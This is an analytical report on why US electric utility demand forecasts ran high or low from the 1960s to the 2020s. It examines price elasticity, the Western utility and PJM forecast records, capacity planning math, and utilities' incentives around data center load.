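Whether growth would recover depended on why it had been so fast in the 1960s. OTA notes that electricity use grew about twice as fast as gross national product (GNP) in that decade. If rising incomes were the reason, growth would return once the economy recovered. But if falling prices were an important part of the reason, growth would stay low unless prices fell again.

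It was hard to tell from national data for the 1960s whether rising incomes or falling prices had driven demand, because both happened together. Comparing states was more useful. In 1970, by Asbury's figures, electricity cost households 1.01 cents per kilowatt-hour in Washington State and 2.75 cents in Massachusetts. Average use per person was 4,750 kilowatt-hours in Washington and 1,570 in Massachusetts, although incomes, winters and the prices of competing fuels were similar. Across 48 states, a 1 percent higher price was associated with about 1.15 percent lower use. The studies that Asbury reviewed also agreed that a given percentage rise in income raised household demand by a smaller percentage, which is hard to reconcile with the view that income alone had driven the boom.

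High use can lower the price of electricity by spreading fixed costs over more sales, so some of the correlation between price and use across states may reflect the effect of use on price. Asbury warned that a simple regression could therefore exaggerate the elasticity. This is less of a problem when comparing Washington with Massachusetts, because Washington's power was cheap mainly due to its dams and public ownership.

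A retrospective report from the 1980s also pointed to price. *NERC summary load forecasts*, which the consultancy National Economic Research Associates and the University of Washington prepared for EPRI, the industry's research institute, examined the forecasts of 1974 to 1983. It suggested that the utilities' forecasts may have been too high because the economy slowed unexpectedly and because the utilities either did not expect higher prices to last or underestimated how strongly demand would respond to them. Underestimating the response is a fault in the forecasting method, but not expecting higher prices to last is a wrong assumption fed into the forecast, which a better demand model would not have fixed.

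Slower economic growth can account for only part of the slowdown. GNP growth fell from 3.8 percent a year in the 1960s to 2.8 percent in the 1970s, while growth in electricity demand fell from 7.1 percent a year in 1960–72 to 2.6 percent in 1973–82. Even if each point of GNP growth had added two points to electricity growth, the weaker economy would explain only 2 points of the 4.5-point drop.

Hudson doubted that price explained the rest, because electricity around 1990 cost little more than in 1970 after inflation, and less than in 1960. But that comparison leaves out the large rise up to 1982 and the fall that followed. If demand responded slowly, the rise would still have been reducing it well into the 1980s. Hudson's other objection is stronger. Oil, gas and coal prices rose much more than electricity prices, which should have pushed factories toward electricity, yet industrial demand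 slowed sharply. Something else must have held it back. NREL mentions more efficient industrial processes and factories that generated their own power, and OTA points to the decline of steel and other metals.

### Testing the equation on the 1970s

The partial-adjustment equation gives a rough idea of how much of the error forecasters could have avoided. Assume a short-run price elasticity of −0.1, a short-run income elasticity of 0.1 and a carryover of 0.9, so that both long-run elasticities are 1.0 in size. In terms of annual growth rates, the equation becomes:

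demand growth = 0.1 × income growth − 0.1 × price growth + 0.9 × last year's demand growth

With the income growth and falling prices of the 1960s, demand growth settles at 3.8 + 2.7 = 6.5 percent a year, somewhat below the actual rate of about 7 percent. If prices instead rise by 4 percent a year from 1970 and income grows by 2.8 percent, demand growth falls from 7.1 percent in 1970 to 4.2 percent in 1974, 2.8 percent in 1977 and 1.1 percent in 1982. It averages 2.5 percent from 1974 to 1982, almost the same as the actual 2.6 percent.

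Some of that agreement is luck. The coefficients are round numbers, and the calculation leaves out the price of gas, which would have raised demand for electricity. It also uses prices and incomes that nobody knew in advance.

A fairer test uses only what a forecaster could have known in 1977. If the forecaster had optimistically assumed that electricity prices would stop rising and that the economy would return to the growth of the 1960s, the equation would have given average demand growth of 3.2 percent a year for the next ten years. The utilities forecast 5.7 percent. For the equation to give that figure, the real price would have had to fall by about 6 percent a year, more than twice as fast as in the 1960s. By using the equation with the optimistic assumptions, the utilities could have avoided most of the error in their 1977 forecast without foreseeing the second oil shock or the recessions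 of the early 1980s.

### How far do the oil shocks excuse the forecasters?

Forecasters in 1974 and 1975 had a good excuse for missing the slowdown. They had no recent experience of a large, lasting rise in energy prices, and the economic models that included price were unproven as forecasting tools. Mount and colleagues had used theirs to predict how price increases would affect consumption, but Asbury judged all the models in the review inadequate for predicting consumption, partly because they left out how demand affects the cost of supply. Asbury did expect the real cost of electricity to rise, however, so rising costs were not a complete surprise in 1974.

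Forecasters also had trouble measuring the response to higher prices while it was still under way. *Slowing the Growth of Energy Consumption* found that the change in total energy use after the 1973–74 price rise was equally consistent with a small response that was soon over and a large one that had barely begun. Projections of energy use in 2010 based on these two explanations differed by almost a factor of two.

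The equation shows why the early data helped so little. In the earlier example, a 20 percent price rise reduces demand by 3.4 percent by the second year and by 16.7 percent in the end. If the first-year elasticity is still −0.1 but only half of demand carries over, the long-run elasticity is −0.2, and the reductions are 2.7 percent and 3.6 percent. Ordinary weather could hide the second-year difference between the two cases.

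In 1984, OTA still could find no published estimate of the long-run response to prices that used data from after the embargo, and it did not know whether the "long run" meant three years or more than ten. Assuming GNP growth of 2.5 percent a year, it calculated that electricity demand could grow between 1.1 and 4.0 percent a year, depending on prices and how customers responded to them.

Uncertainty of this kind justifies a wide range or a forecast near the middle, but the utilities' forecasts stayed close to the optimistic end. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *What if Elasticity is Changing?* recalls that after the embargo, utility executives expected sales to resume their former robust growth, while a few people in the industry suspected that customers were reacting to price. In 1977, the industry's research magazine, EPRI Journal, was still forecasting "robust growth" in demand.

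The slow pace of the later revisions is the strongest evidence against the utilities. If 2.6 percent was the right answer, their 1977 forecast of annual growth was 3.1 percentage points too high. They cut it by half a point in 1978, about a sixth of the excess, and by another half point in 1979, about a fifth of what was left. Neither the embargo nor the price rise that followed it was new by then. The biggest cut, 0.7 points, came in 1980, after oil prices had jumped again, and the utilities can fairly say that this second shock was new. Even so, the 4.0 percent they forecast that year was well above the growth they had seen since 1973.

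By 1983 the utilities' growth forecast was 2.8 percent, which was about right, but they kept cutting it. Demand revived in the second half of that year. According to *Current utility long-term forecasts of electric demand*, a trade magazine article from the time, the utilities attributed the revival to weather and may have overlooked that real electricity rates were falling. Forecasters had been similarly slow to recognize the effect of rising prices. The Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, later estimated that price effects added between 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points to sales growth in each year from 1986 to 1989.

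Demand grew by about 3 percent a year from 1986 to 1991, while the ten-year forecasts stayed near 2 percent. Even one year ahead, the utilities' energy forecasts were too low by 2.1 percent for 1987, 2.9 percent for 1988 and 1.7 percent for 1989. Hudson found that the utilities raised each new forecast by little more than the latest miss, which corrected the starting point but left the growth rate unchanged. Extreme weather explained some of the misses, and the forecasts for 1990 and 1991 were nearly exact as the economy weakened. Hudson still expected the forecasts for the 1990s to prove too low, and NERC later conceded that it had substantially underestimated demand, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand*.

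## Why did utility forecasts run high again in the 2000s and 2010s?

After running low in the mid-1990s, most forecasts overshot again in the 2000s, and EIA's editions of 2001 to 2007 overshot by more than any others in its record. The recession of 2007 to 2009 explains much of the early error. But by the early 2010s, PJM's model would have overshot even with a correct economic forecast, largely because it left out the spread of more efficient appliances. PJM's records show how much each fault in its model contributed to the error, and a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, shows what happened at individual utilities.

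### Twelve utilities in the West

*Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) compared the forecasts in plans that twelve Western utilities produced between 2003 and 2007 with actual load through 2014, giving seven to eleven years of results for each utility. The twelve served about a third of the region's customers. The study left out California's three big investor-owned utilities, which planned under different rules. Where a plan listed savings from efficiency programs separately, the study subtracted them so that the forecast measured the same thing as actual sales.

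In the table, the total energy error is total forecast use minus total actual use over the period, divided by total actual use. The growth rates are annual averages through 2014.

| Utility | Plan | Total energy error | Energy growth, forecast / actual | Peak growth, forecast / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland General Electric | 2007 | +19% | 2.6% / 0.2% | 1.9% / 0.8% |
| Avista | 2005 | +17% | 1.7% / −0.1% | 1.8% / 0.4% |
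| Nevada Power | 2006 | +13% | 2.3% / 0.1% | 2.4% / −0.1% |
| Sierra Pacific Power | 2004 | +12% | 1.4% / −0.9% | 1.7% / 3.4% |
| Idaho Power | 2006 | +10% | 1.4% / −0.1% | 1.4% / 0.4% |
| Public Service Co. of New Mexico | 2007 | +7% | 2.2% / −1.4% | 1.9% / −0.8% |
| Public Service Co. of Colorado | 2003 | +6% | 1.8% / −0.4% | 2.1% / −0.5% |
| Los Angeles (city utility) | 2006 | +6% | 0.6% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 1.8% |
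| PacifiCorp | 2004 | +6% | 1.9% / 1.3% | 1.3% / 1.3% |
| Seattle City Light | 2006 | +5% | 1.1% / 0.2% | 1.7% / 1.2% |
| Puget Sound Energy | 2005 | +1% | 1.7% / −0.2% | 1.1% / 0.8% |
| NorthWestern Energy | 2004 | −2% | 0.6% / 1.2% | none / 4.1% |

Eleven of the twelve utilities overestimated energy use, and the group as a whole overestimated it by 7.5 percent. The exception was NorthWestern, where energy use grew twice as fast as forecast. Peak forecasts were less consistently high. Of the eleven utilities that published one, eight overestimated peak growth, PacifiCorp got it right, and Los Angeles and Sierra Pacific underestimated it while overestimating energy use. Several utilities reported that their load factors had fallen, which means that peak demand rose relative to sales.

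Puget Sound Energy's forecast was only 1 percent too high over the whole period, even though it predicted growth of 1.7 percent a year and sales shrank. The forecast must have started well below actual use and finished well above it, so the errors largely cancelled out in the total.

Carvallo and colleagues could not adjust the actual loads for weather. They doubt this matters, because temperatures in the Pacific region were normal in every year they studied except 2014, which was warm. But every growth rate in the table ends in 2014, so that year's warm weather may have raised some of the actual peaks and reduced electric heating.

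### The recovery that utilities kept expecting

Nobody writing a plan in 2005 could have dated the recession, so the more telling evidence comes from later plans. Utilities updated their forecasts every two or three years, and most kept overestimating growth to 2014 even when 2014 was only two or three years away:

| Utility | First year of each forecast | Forecast growth to 2014 | Actual growth to 2014 |
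|---|---|---|---|
| Avista | 2006, 2007, 2009, 2011 | 2.4%, 2.6%, 1.8%, 1.6% | −0.1%, −0.4%, −0.4%, −1.1% |
| Idaho Power | 2006, 2008, 2010, 2012 | 1.8%, 1.6%, 2.0%, 2.1% | −0.1%, −0.8%, 0.9%, −0.4% |
| Portland General Electric | 2007, 2009, 2012 | 1.8%, 2.1%, 2.3% | 0.2%, 0.1%, −0.2% |

(These rates don't match the first table exactly. For PacifiCorp's 2004 plan the two sets even disagree about direction, since this one has growth of 1.1 percent forecast and 1.5 percent actual. PacifiCorp's later forecasts were all too high.)

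Most of the utilities assumed that the recession would end in a quick recovery, as earlier ones usually had. Avista lowered its forecasts, but too slowly. In both its 2009 and 2011 plans, it expected the recession to end by 2011, and it did not report until 2015 that jobs and population in its territory had begun to recover. Idaho Power and Portland General raised their forecasts. Idaho Power cut its projection of long-run household growth from 1.7 percent a year in 2006 to 1.2 percent in 2011, but it expected load to grow faster over the next few years, as it would in a rebound.

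About three-quarters of the utilities took their economic and population forecasts from outside sources. By the later plans, seven of the twelve used the same firm, IHS Global Insight, so they would tend to share any error in its forecasts. An anonymous planner told the researchers that the county forecasts from an outside provider had consistently overstated the speed and strength of the recovery.

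In *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning*, the journal version of the study, Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2018) call overestimated economic growth a key reason for the errors. They could not say how much it contributed, because no utility had published enough detail for anyone to rerun its model with different inputs.

### Did more complex models do better?

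More complex models were only slightly more accurate, at best. Carvallo and colleagues rated eleven of the utilities' models as simple, intermediate or complex, according to the variables and techniques they used. (Portland General's plan did not describe its model.) The 2016 report found less error with the more complex models, and the 2018 article describes complexity and accuracy as "mildly correlated".

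Which group of models did best depends on how error is measured. The total energy errors in the table, ignoring signs, average 4 percent for the three complex models, 10 percent for the five intermediate ones and 7 percent for the three simple ones. The gap between forecast and actual annual growth averages 1.4 percentage points for the intermediate models, 1.6 for the complex ones and 2.2 for the simple ones. With only eleven utilities, all hit by the same recession, neither ranking is strong evidence. The three utilities whose models combined appliance counts with regression did not do much better than the rest.

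A complex model can also use a badly chosen price elasticity. Four utilities reported elasticities between −0.10 and −0.20, but none said whether these were first-year or long-run responses. The distinction matters because, in the partial-adjustment equation that fits the 1970s, the long-run response is ten times the first-year response.

### Low-growth cases and what utilities bought

Most of the plans also contained high and low forecasts, which should have prepared the utilities for slow growth. But of the nine utilities that published a low forecast for energy, seven had actual growth below it. Colorado's range was the narrowest, at 1.6 to 2.0 percent a year, and its energy use shrank by 0.4 percent a year.

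A low-load case is useful only if the utility has decided how it would respond to load that low. About half of the older plans either didn't test different load levels or kept the same list of power plants at every level. In plans that did adjust the list, low or high load changed the capacity needed by as much as 20 to 40 percent. Load also affected total cost far more than the choice among sets of power plants, which utilities spent most of their planning effort comparing. Yet few utilities specified in their plans what they would postpone or cancel if load fell short. Utah's regulators did require PacifiCorp to set out in advance how it would respond to particular outcomes.

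Avista and Idaho Power proposed to rely on small plants that they could speed up or delay, while Portland General proposed to rely on buying and selling power in the wholesale market. Relying on the market works less well in a recession, because neighboring utilities have surplus power to sell at the same time.

The utilities acquired most of the capacity they had planned. They had forecast about 9 GW of peak growth by 2014 and planned about 12 GW of new capacity, counting only what would be available at the peak, and they acquired about 11 GW. Between 2007 and 2014 alone they added more than 8 GW, while their combined peak grew by less than 1 GW. Retirements of old plants account for about a third of the excess. Renewable energy mandates and a wish to be ready for a sudden rebound in demand may explain some of the rest, but the study did not measure either.

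Carvallo and colleagues conclude that forecast accuracy may matter less for procurement than people believe, since purchases did not follow load. But purchases did follow the original plans, which were based on the original forecasts, so the figures could also mean that the first forecast mattered a great deal and later corrections had little effect.

### Separating wrong inputs from a wrong model

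To find out how much of an error came from wrong inputs and how much from a wrong model, an analyst takes the old model, with its original equations, and reruns it with the inputs that actually occurred:

input part = (original forecast − rerun) / actual

model part = (rerun − actual) / actual

The two parts add up to the total forecast error.

Suppose a utility has a peak load of 10,000 MW. In the years used to fit its model, the economy grew by 3 percent a year and the peak by 1.8 percent, so in the model peak load grows 0.6 times as fast as the economy. The utility assumes another decade of 3 percent economic growth, but the economy grows by only 1.5 percent a year. After ten years, the weather-adjusted peak is 10,200 MW.

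| | Economic growth used | Peak in year 10 | Difference from actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 3.0% | 11,953 MW | +17.2% |
| Old model, rerun | 1.5% | 10,937 MW | +7.2% |
| Actual | | 10,200 MW | |

The inaccurate economic forecast contributed 10.0 percentage points of the error. Flaws in the model contributed another 7.2 points, which would have remained even if the economic forecast had been correct.

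Suppose the model was wrong because it left out efficiency. Each point of economic growth adds 0.8 points to load growth, and better appliances reduce load growth each year. While the utility was collecting its data, the economy grew by 3 percent a year and appliances subtracted 0.6 points, so load grew by 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 = 1.8 percent a year. In the next decade, economic growth falls to 1.5 percent and appliances subtract 1.0 point, so load grows by 0.8 × 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.2 percent a year. The faster efficiency gains explain part of the miss. But even at the old pace of 0.6 points, load would have grown by only 0.6 percent a year, compared with 0.9 percent in the rerun model. The steady savings from efficiency had appeared in the model as a weaker link between load and the economy, so the model could not show that the savings continued when the economy slowed.

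The input error and the model error can also have opposite signs. If the actual peak had been 12,000 MW, the original forecast would have been almost exactly right, because an input error of +8.5 percent would have offset a model error of −8.9 percent. EIA's early forecasts of total energy use were accurate for a similar reason.

### How much did each cause contribute at PJM?

PJM ran this kind of test on its own model, so its records show how much several of the causes contributed. The records cover only one region and one model, and the amounts would differ elsewhere.

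The recession and the forecasts of recovery were the first source of error. PJM buys its economic forecasts from Moody's Analytics, which after 2009 kept predicting a burst of growth that did not happen. In its 2016 whitepaper, PJM calculated its old model's three-year-ahead errors twice, once with the economic forecast available at the time and once with a more recent one. Most of the error came from the economic forecast in the early years, but a growing share came from the model later. Falin (2015), in *Updates to Load Forecast Methodology*, put the old model's average absolute error three years ahead at 6.6 percent. That test already used economic data from July 2015, so wrong economic forecasts can explain little of the error.

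Efficiency was the largest fault in the model. When PJM redesigned the model for its 2016 forecast, it worked out how much each change moved the forecast three years ahead:

| Change to the model | Summer peak | Winter peak |
|---|---|---|
| Data on appliance ownership and efficiency | −3.4% | −4.4% |
| New weather equations and statistical corrections | −1.4% | +1.4% |
| Rooftop and other small-scale solar | −0.4% | 0 |
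| Shorter weather history | +1.1% | −0.6% |
| Total (rounded) | −4.1% | −3.7% |

These are revisions rather than errors, but they show what the old model left out. The appliance data brought the forecast's starting point closer to recent loads and added EIA's projections of future efficiency. PJM found that these projections lowered summer growth by about 0.4 percent a year, or roughly 1.2 percent over three years, so most of the 3.4 percent came from the better starting point.

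A regression on the economy would miss efficiency gains like those in air conditioners. In 2006 the federal minimum efficiency rating for new central units rose from 10 to 13, which cuts the electricity needed for the same cooling by 23 percent. A unit lasts about 19 years, so about one in 19 homes with central air replaces its unit each year, and the standard kept reducing load for almost two decades. Lighting also became more efficient, but PJM's breakdown doesn't separate it from refrigerators and other equipment.

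Forecasters can also overestimate how much efficiency gains reduce peak demand. Air conditioner ratings describe average efficiency over a season. A typical unit rated 18 uses 28 percent less electricity over a summer than one rated 13, but only about 15 percent less on a 95-degree afternoon, when demand is likely to peak. After a consultant hired by some of PJM's stakeholders pointed this out, PJM switched to ratings for hot days, which made its forecasts about 10 percent more accurate in tests.

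Forecasts could also miss savings from utility efficiency programs. Brattle's *Quantifying the Amount and Economic Impacts of Missing Energy Efficiency* describes PJM's earlier method, which counted these savings only if they were already reflected in historical load or had been sold in PJM's capacity auction, where PJM buys commitments from power plants and other resources. The grid operators of New England and New York were already adjusting their forecasts for the remaining savings.

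The shift from industry to services is harder to measure, and PJM's breakdown does not include it. The old model summarized the economy in a single index of national and regional output, population, households, income and non-manufacturing employment. A dollar of output counted the same whether a steel mill or a bank produced it, even though the mill uses far more electricity to produce it. Among the Western utilities, those with a larger share of industrial load generally had larger errors. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this is partly because companies tell the utility when they plan to open or expand a factory, but rarely when they plan to close one.

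Rooftop solar was a minor cause of PJM's high forecasts in those years. PJM expected it to supply about 574 MW at the 2016 summer peak, well under 1 percent of load, and nothing at the winter peak, which usually comes around seven in the evening. It expected the summer figure to grow to about 2,400 MW by 2031.

Several of these causes stemmed from a model fitted to years in which electricity use and the economy had grown together. PJM's data began in 1998. In 2013 its staff tried to repair the old model without adding energy efficiency to it. Splitting the economic index into its parts fitted past loads better, but it gave some variables effects in the wrong direction and made the forecasts very unstable. Dropping the oldest data made little difference until the staff cut at least eight years, which also made the forecasts unstable. Marking the recession years in the model made no difference.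 Adding a term for large changes in electricity prices helped in the areas that had experienced them, but none of these repairs won enough support, and PJM kept the old model that year. In 2014 the staff concluded that the relationship between load and the economy had broken down, partly because efficiency was improving faster.

### Did the new methods improve accuracy?

The Western utilities with larger errors tended to change their forecasting methods more, but they made different changes. Sierra Pacific moved from regression to a model that includes appliance counts. Avista adopted a purely statistical method that extrapolates from past values. Several utilities added electric vehicles to their forecasts. Carvallo and colleagues found no evidence that these changes reduced the errors.

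PJM made its changes in stages. The stopgap in its 2015 forecast lowered the starting point, which accounted for 1.1 percentage points of a 2.6 percent cut in the forecast for 2018, according to PJM's *Draft 2015 Load Forecast* (2014). The 2016 forecast used the redesigned model with appliance data. PJM showed early results from that model in the spring of 2015, but that August it still used the old model's forecast in auctions to buy capacity for the next few years.

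Consumer groups objected. They calculated that PJM's forecasts at the time of its auctions had been 6.25 percent too high on average, and that the new model would lower the forecasts by about 7,000 MW and could save customers more than $600 million. PJM replied that the model was unfinished, partly because it still had to make sure the forecast properly accounted for efficiency that companies were selling in the auction. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates PJM, sided with it in *Order Denying Complaint* (2015).

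In Falin's tests on past data, the new model's average absolute error three years ahead was 1.5 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the old model. But the comparison covered only the ten highest-load days in each of four summers, and the new model used appliance data as of 2014, which a forecaster in 2009 would not have had. PJM's staff had also designed the model after seeing how those summers turned out.

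In a later test with fairer inputs, Falin (2021), in *PJM Load Forecast Accuracy*, ran the 2021 model using only the information available when each earlier forecast was made. From the 2017 vintage on, the errors were within about 1 percent, except in the pandemic year of 2020. But the 2021 model did not exist in 2017, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate PJM's published forecasts were.

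The published forecasts kept running high. In *What's With the PJM Load Forecast??*, the consultant James Wilson (2024) counted 17 years in a row, ending in 2023, in which PJM overestimated the next summer's weather-adjusted peak. If high and low misses had been equally likely, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 131,000. The count doesn't measure the size of the misses, which may have become small. It also depends on how PJM adjusts for weather. When PJM redesigned its model, the existing method produced a considerably different history of past peaks, and PJM replaced it.

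The errors probably did shrink after 2016, but the forecasts still ran high, and the model accounts for only part of the improvement. PJM's weather-adjusted peak was flat or falling for well over a decade, according to Wilson. In such a period, any forecast of almost no growth will be nearly right. By 2021 PJM was projecting growth of only 0.2 percent a year for 15 years and a summer peak of 151,503 MW in 2024. Falin called this reasonable because recent peaks had already reached the levels forecast for the next five years.

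Like the forecasts of the 2000s, that argument relied on the recent past, and it did not allow for a new kind of demand. Appliance data could not have revealed the coming growth of data centers, which PJM now forecasts separately. For the rest of its load, PJM (2023) fitted its models of homes, businesses and industry only to the years 2012 to 2021. Those years exclude the period when load grew along with the economy, but they contain hardly any growth that could be used to model an upturn.

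## Do utilities and planners gain from forecasting high?

PJM overestimated the next summer's peak demand 17 years in a row, which raises the question of whether anyone wanted high forecasts. Planners may have a good reason to aim high, because a power shortage usually costs more than a surplus. Many utilities also earn a return on what they build, which may give them a selfish reason to do the same. Neither motive explains much of the overestimation before 2020, most of which looks like plain error. But both deserve more attention now, because the utilities that tell PJM how much data center load to expect also build the lines to serve it, and other customers share the cost.

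### How much capacity to build

A planner has to choose an amount of capacity, *K*, before knowing what demand will be. Suppose each gigawatt of surplus costs *h*, mainly the expense of a plant nobody needed, and each gigawatt of shortage costs *s*, which includes the damage from blackouts. One more gigawatt saves *s* if demand turns out to be above *K* and wastes *h* if it doesn't. The planner should keep adding capacity until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

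*s* × P(demand > *K*) = *h* × P(demand ≤ *K*)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this becomes:

P(demand ≤ *K*) = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

If a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, the right-hand side is 9/10, and the planner should build enough to have a 90 percent chance of covering demand. Suppose the planner expects demand of 100 GW, and forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 GW. The 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the planner should build for 100 + 1.28 × 8, or about 110 GW.

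The next table compares three choices, counting the cost of one gigawatt of surplus as 1.

| Capacity | Chance of a shortage | Expected cost of shortage | Expected cost of surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 50% | 28.7 | 3.2 | 31.9 |
| 110 GW | 11% | 3.6 | 10.4 | 14.0 |
| 120 GW | 0.6% | 0.1 | 20.0 | 20.2 |

The extra 10 GW will usually sit idle, but it cuts the expected cost by more than half. Adding another 10 GW would cost more than it saves.

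The size of the buffer depends on the cost ratio and the uncertainty. If a shortage costs only three times as much as a surplus, the planner should build for 105 GW. If the standard deviation is 16 GW, as it might be at a longer horizon, the 110 GW becomes about 120. A planner can also reduce the harm from a shortage. In January 2026, PJM's board (2026) set out a plan to curtail new large loads that don't bring their own generation before other emergency cuts. If a data center can switch to backup generators for a few hours, curtailing it does less harm than blacking out a town, so the region needs less spare capacity.

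### Why a capacity target makes a bad forecast

In this example the planner should build for 110 GW, but the forecast is still 100 GW. If the planner publishes 110 GW as the forecast, it will be too high about nine times in ten, and by roughly 10 percent on average. Anyone who later checks the record will find a bias, even though the planner made no mistake about demand. The inflated number also misleads people who use it for other purposes. For example, a finance department that spreads the utility's costs over sales that are unlikely to happen will set rates too low to recover those costs.

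Publishing 110 GW also leads to double counting, because planners normally add a reserve margin to the forecast peak. PJM's margin already allows for errors in the demand forecast as well as for the performance of power plants, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM's target for the year starting in June 2027 is 20 percent. With that margin, a forecast of 100 GW requires 120 GW of capacity, and a forecast of 110 GW requires 132 GW. The additional 12 GW covers a risk that the margin already allowed for.

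PJM's 17 high forecasts don't appear to have come from this kind of caution. PJM intends its base forecast to be the median, and in its own tests it traced the errors to its economic forecasts and its model. Caution could in principle have produced the same result, since a forecaster who aimed for the 90th percentile every year would have about a one in six chance of forecasting high all 17 times, if the years were independent.

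Caution doesn't explain the twelve Western utilities' forecasts well either. A utility that padded its forecasts for safety would pad peak demand most, but these utilities overestimated energy use more consistently than peak growth.

### What utilities earn from building

An investor-owned utility under traditional regulation passes its fuel and operating costs on to customers without a profit. It earns its profit on its rate base, which is the value of its plants and lines after depreciation. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed what follows if regulators allow a return above the utility's cost of capital. The utility can then raise its profit by using more capital than the cheapest way of supplying its customers would require. In simplified form:

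yearly gain to shareholders = (allowed return − cost of capital) × rate base

If the allowed return is 10 percent and capital costs 8 percent, a $1 billion plant brings shareholders an extra $20 million in its first year and less as it depreciates. If the cost of capital rises to 11 percent before regulators adjust the return, the same plant loses them $10 million. High inflation made that a real risk in the 1970s, when utilities overestimated demand most.

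The allowed return also changes the capacity rule. When customers pay for surplus plants, *h* is close to zero for the utility, whatever its value for customers, and *s* / (*s* + *h*) is close to 1. The utility then does best by building as much as its regulator will approve, and a high forecast helps it get that approval.

Averch and Johnson's argument, though, is about how a utility supplies a given demand, not how it forecasts demand. A utility could respond to the incentive by choosing expensive plants over cheap ones and still forecast accurately. Only evidence can show whether utilities also inflate their forecasts.

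The evidence that utilities and planners forecast high because they gain from it is mostly circumstantial. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents utility customers, accused utilities of this in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), a letter to PJM. Utilities had asked PJM to count about 60 GW of new large load by 2030, compared with 33 GW in the previous year's forecast. The office pointed out that these utilities gain by expanding their rate base, while captive customers bear the risk if the load never comes. It did not test whether this incentive had affected the numbers. It also described a "land rush" among data center developers, which would have raised the requests even without the incentive.

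The Western utilities' purchases followed their plans even though load did not. Profit could explain this, but caution or slowness to cancel projects could explain it equally well.

If profit were the main cause, investor-owned utilities should have larger errors than public ones facing the same economy. The ten investor-owned utilities in the Western group overestimated energy use by 8.9 percent on average, and the two city-owned ones, Los Angeles and Seattle, by 5.5 percent. This difference fits the profit explanation, but two city-owned utilities are too few to support a conclusion. The two most accurate utilities, Puget Sound Energy and NorthWestern, were also investor-owned.

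Forecasters with no financial stake in new power plants have made errors at least as large as those of utilities. EIA earns no return on power plants, yet its ten-year forecasts from 2001 to 2007 were 16.6 percent too high on average. In the late 1980s, utilities forecast too little growth even though they still earned a return on capital. An incentive that always favors high forecasts can't by itself explain errors that changed direction, but it may have made utilities and their regulators less eager to question a high forecast.

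Utilities reply that the load is real. Vincent Sorgi, chief executive of PPL, which owns a large Pennsylvania utility, told analysts that the "near-term risk of overbuilding generation simply does not exist", according to Levy (2025), in *Some consumers are paying to power data centers that don’t exist yet*. PPL said that the projects in its forecast were backed by contracts with financial commitments, often of tens of millions of dollars. Those commitments are good evidence that customers are serious, but they are small beside the roughly $30 billion that a one-gigawatt data center costs, by the Maryland office's estimate. Sorgi was also talking about power plants. Pennsylvania requires its regulated utilities to keep generation separate from delivery, so PPL's utility earns its regulated return on wires, which it could still overbuild.

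In July 2026 Exelon, which also owns utilities in PJM's territory, lowered its estimate of "high probability" projects from 18 GW to 11 GW. This suggests that the earlier figure was too high, but a company inflating its forecasts on purpose would have had little reason to announce the reduction.

### Five reactors in Washington State

The Washington Public Power Supply System became the best-known American case of building for demand that did not arrive, even though it was a public agency with no shareholders to reward. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* reports that electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown by 7 percent a year for two decades, fast enough to double every ten years. Forecasters in the late 1960s and early 1970s extended that trend and predicted serious shortages by the 1980s. The agency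 started building five nuclear reactors, financed partly with municipal bonds.

Demand then fell far short of the forecasts, and the agency finished only one of the reactors. In July 1983 it announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion in bonds, the largest public bond default in US history. The bonds lost nearly 90 percent of their value almost at once, and settlements took another decade. Some customers in the region still pay every month for the unfinished reactors.

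Fear of a shortage was a sensible reason to build something, and most utilities then relied on trend lines to forecast demand. But the trend line left out price, and customers would have to pay for the reactors through higher rates, which made demand less likely to reach the forecast. With a long-run price elasticity of about −1, a 50 percent price increase would eventually have cut demand by about a third.

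### What a shortage costs

Forecasting too low can also hurt customers. In August 2020, heat waves across the West pushed California's demand above the level planners had prepared for. Partly for that reason, grid operators ordered utilities to cut off customers on August 14 and 15, and nearly half a million people lost power, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The immediate cause was weather rather than a mistaken long-range forecast, but a region that has built too little capacity will face such shortages more often.

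In a September 2026 study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, the consultancy Synapse estimated how often PJM's grid would run short of power. PJM plans for shortages on no more than 0.1 days a year, or one day in ten years. If PJM's 2026 forecast is right and governments take no further action, Synapse expects shortages on 0.59 days in 2030, nearly six times the standard. With even more data centers and less new supply, it expects 13.2 days. With no new data centers, it expects PJM to meet the standard. So if planners ignored the data centers and they were built anyway, the grid would be much less reliable.

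The two kinds of error fall on different people:

| | Forecast too high | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Pay for plants and lines they don't need | Lose power, or pay very high prices |
| Shareholders of a regulated utility | Earn a return on the extra investment, unless regulators refuse to let the utility charge for it | Miss the return on what the utility didn't build |
| Owners of competing power plants | Receive higher payments for capacity | Receive less for capacity at first, then high prices when power is short |
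| Lenders | Lose money if the borrower can't recover the cost | Lose little |

Customers lose whether forecasts are too high or too low, so their advocates want accurate forecasts, not merely low ones. A utility with surplus capacity can recover part of the loss by selling it to others, though a surplus transmission line is much harder to resell. Before an auction in February 2026, four utilities owned by American Electric Power asked FERC for permission to sell up to 750 MW of capacity. PJM's market monitor and a group of power plant owners said the utilities appeared to have bought it for data centers that never came, Utility Dive reported. The utilities had a market for the capacity because the rest of PJM was short.

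### The bill from PJM's capacity auctions

PJM buys capacity in auctions, normally three years ahead, and its load forecast determines how much it tries to buy. A forecast can therefore raise customers' bills years before anyone knows whether it was right. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the prices, each for a delivery year that begins in June:

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day |
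|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

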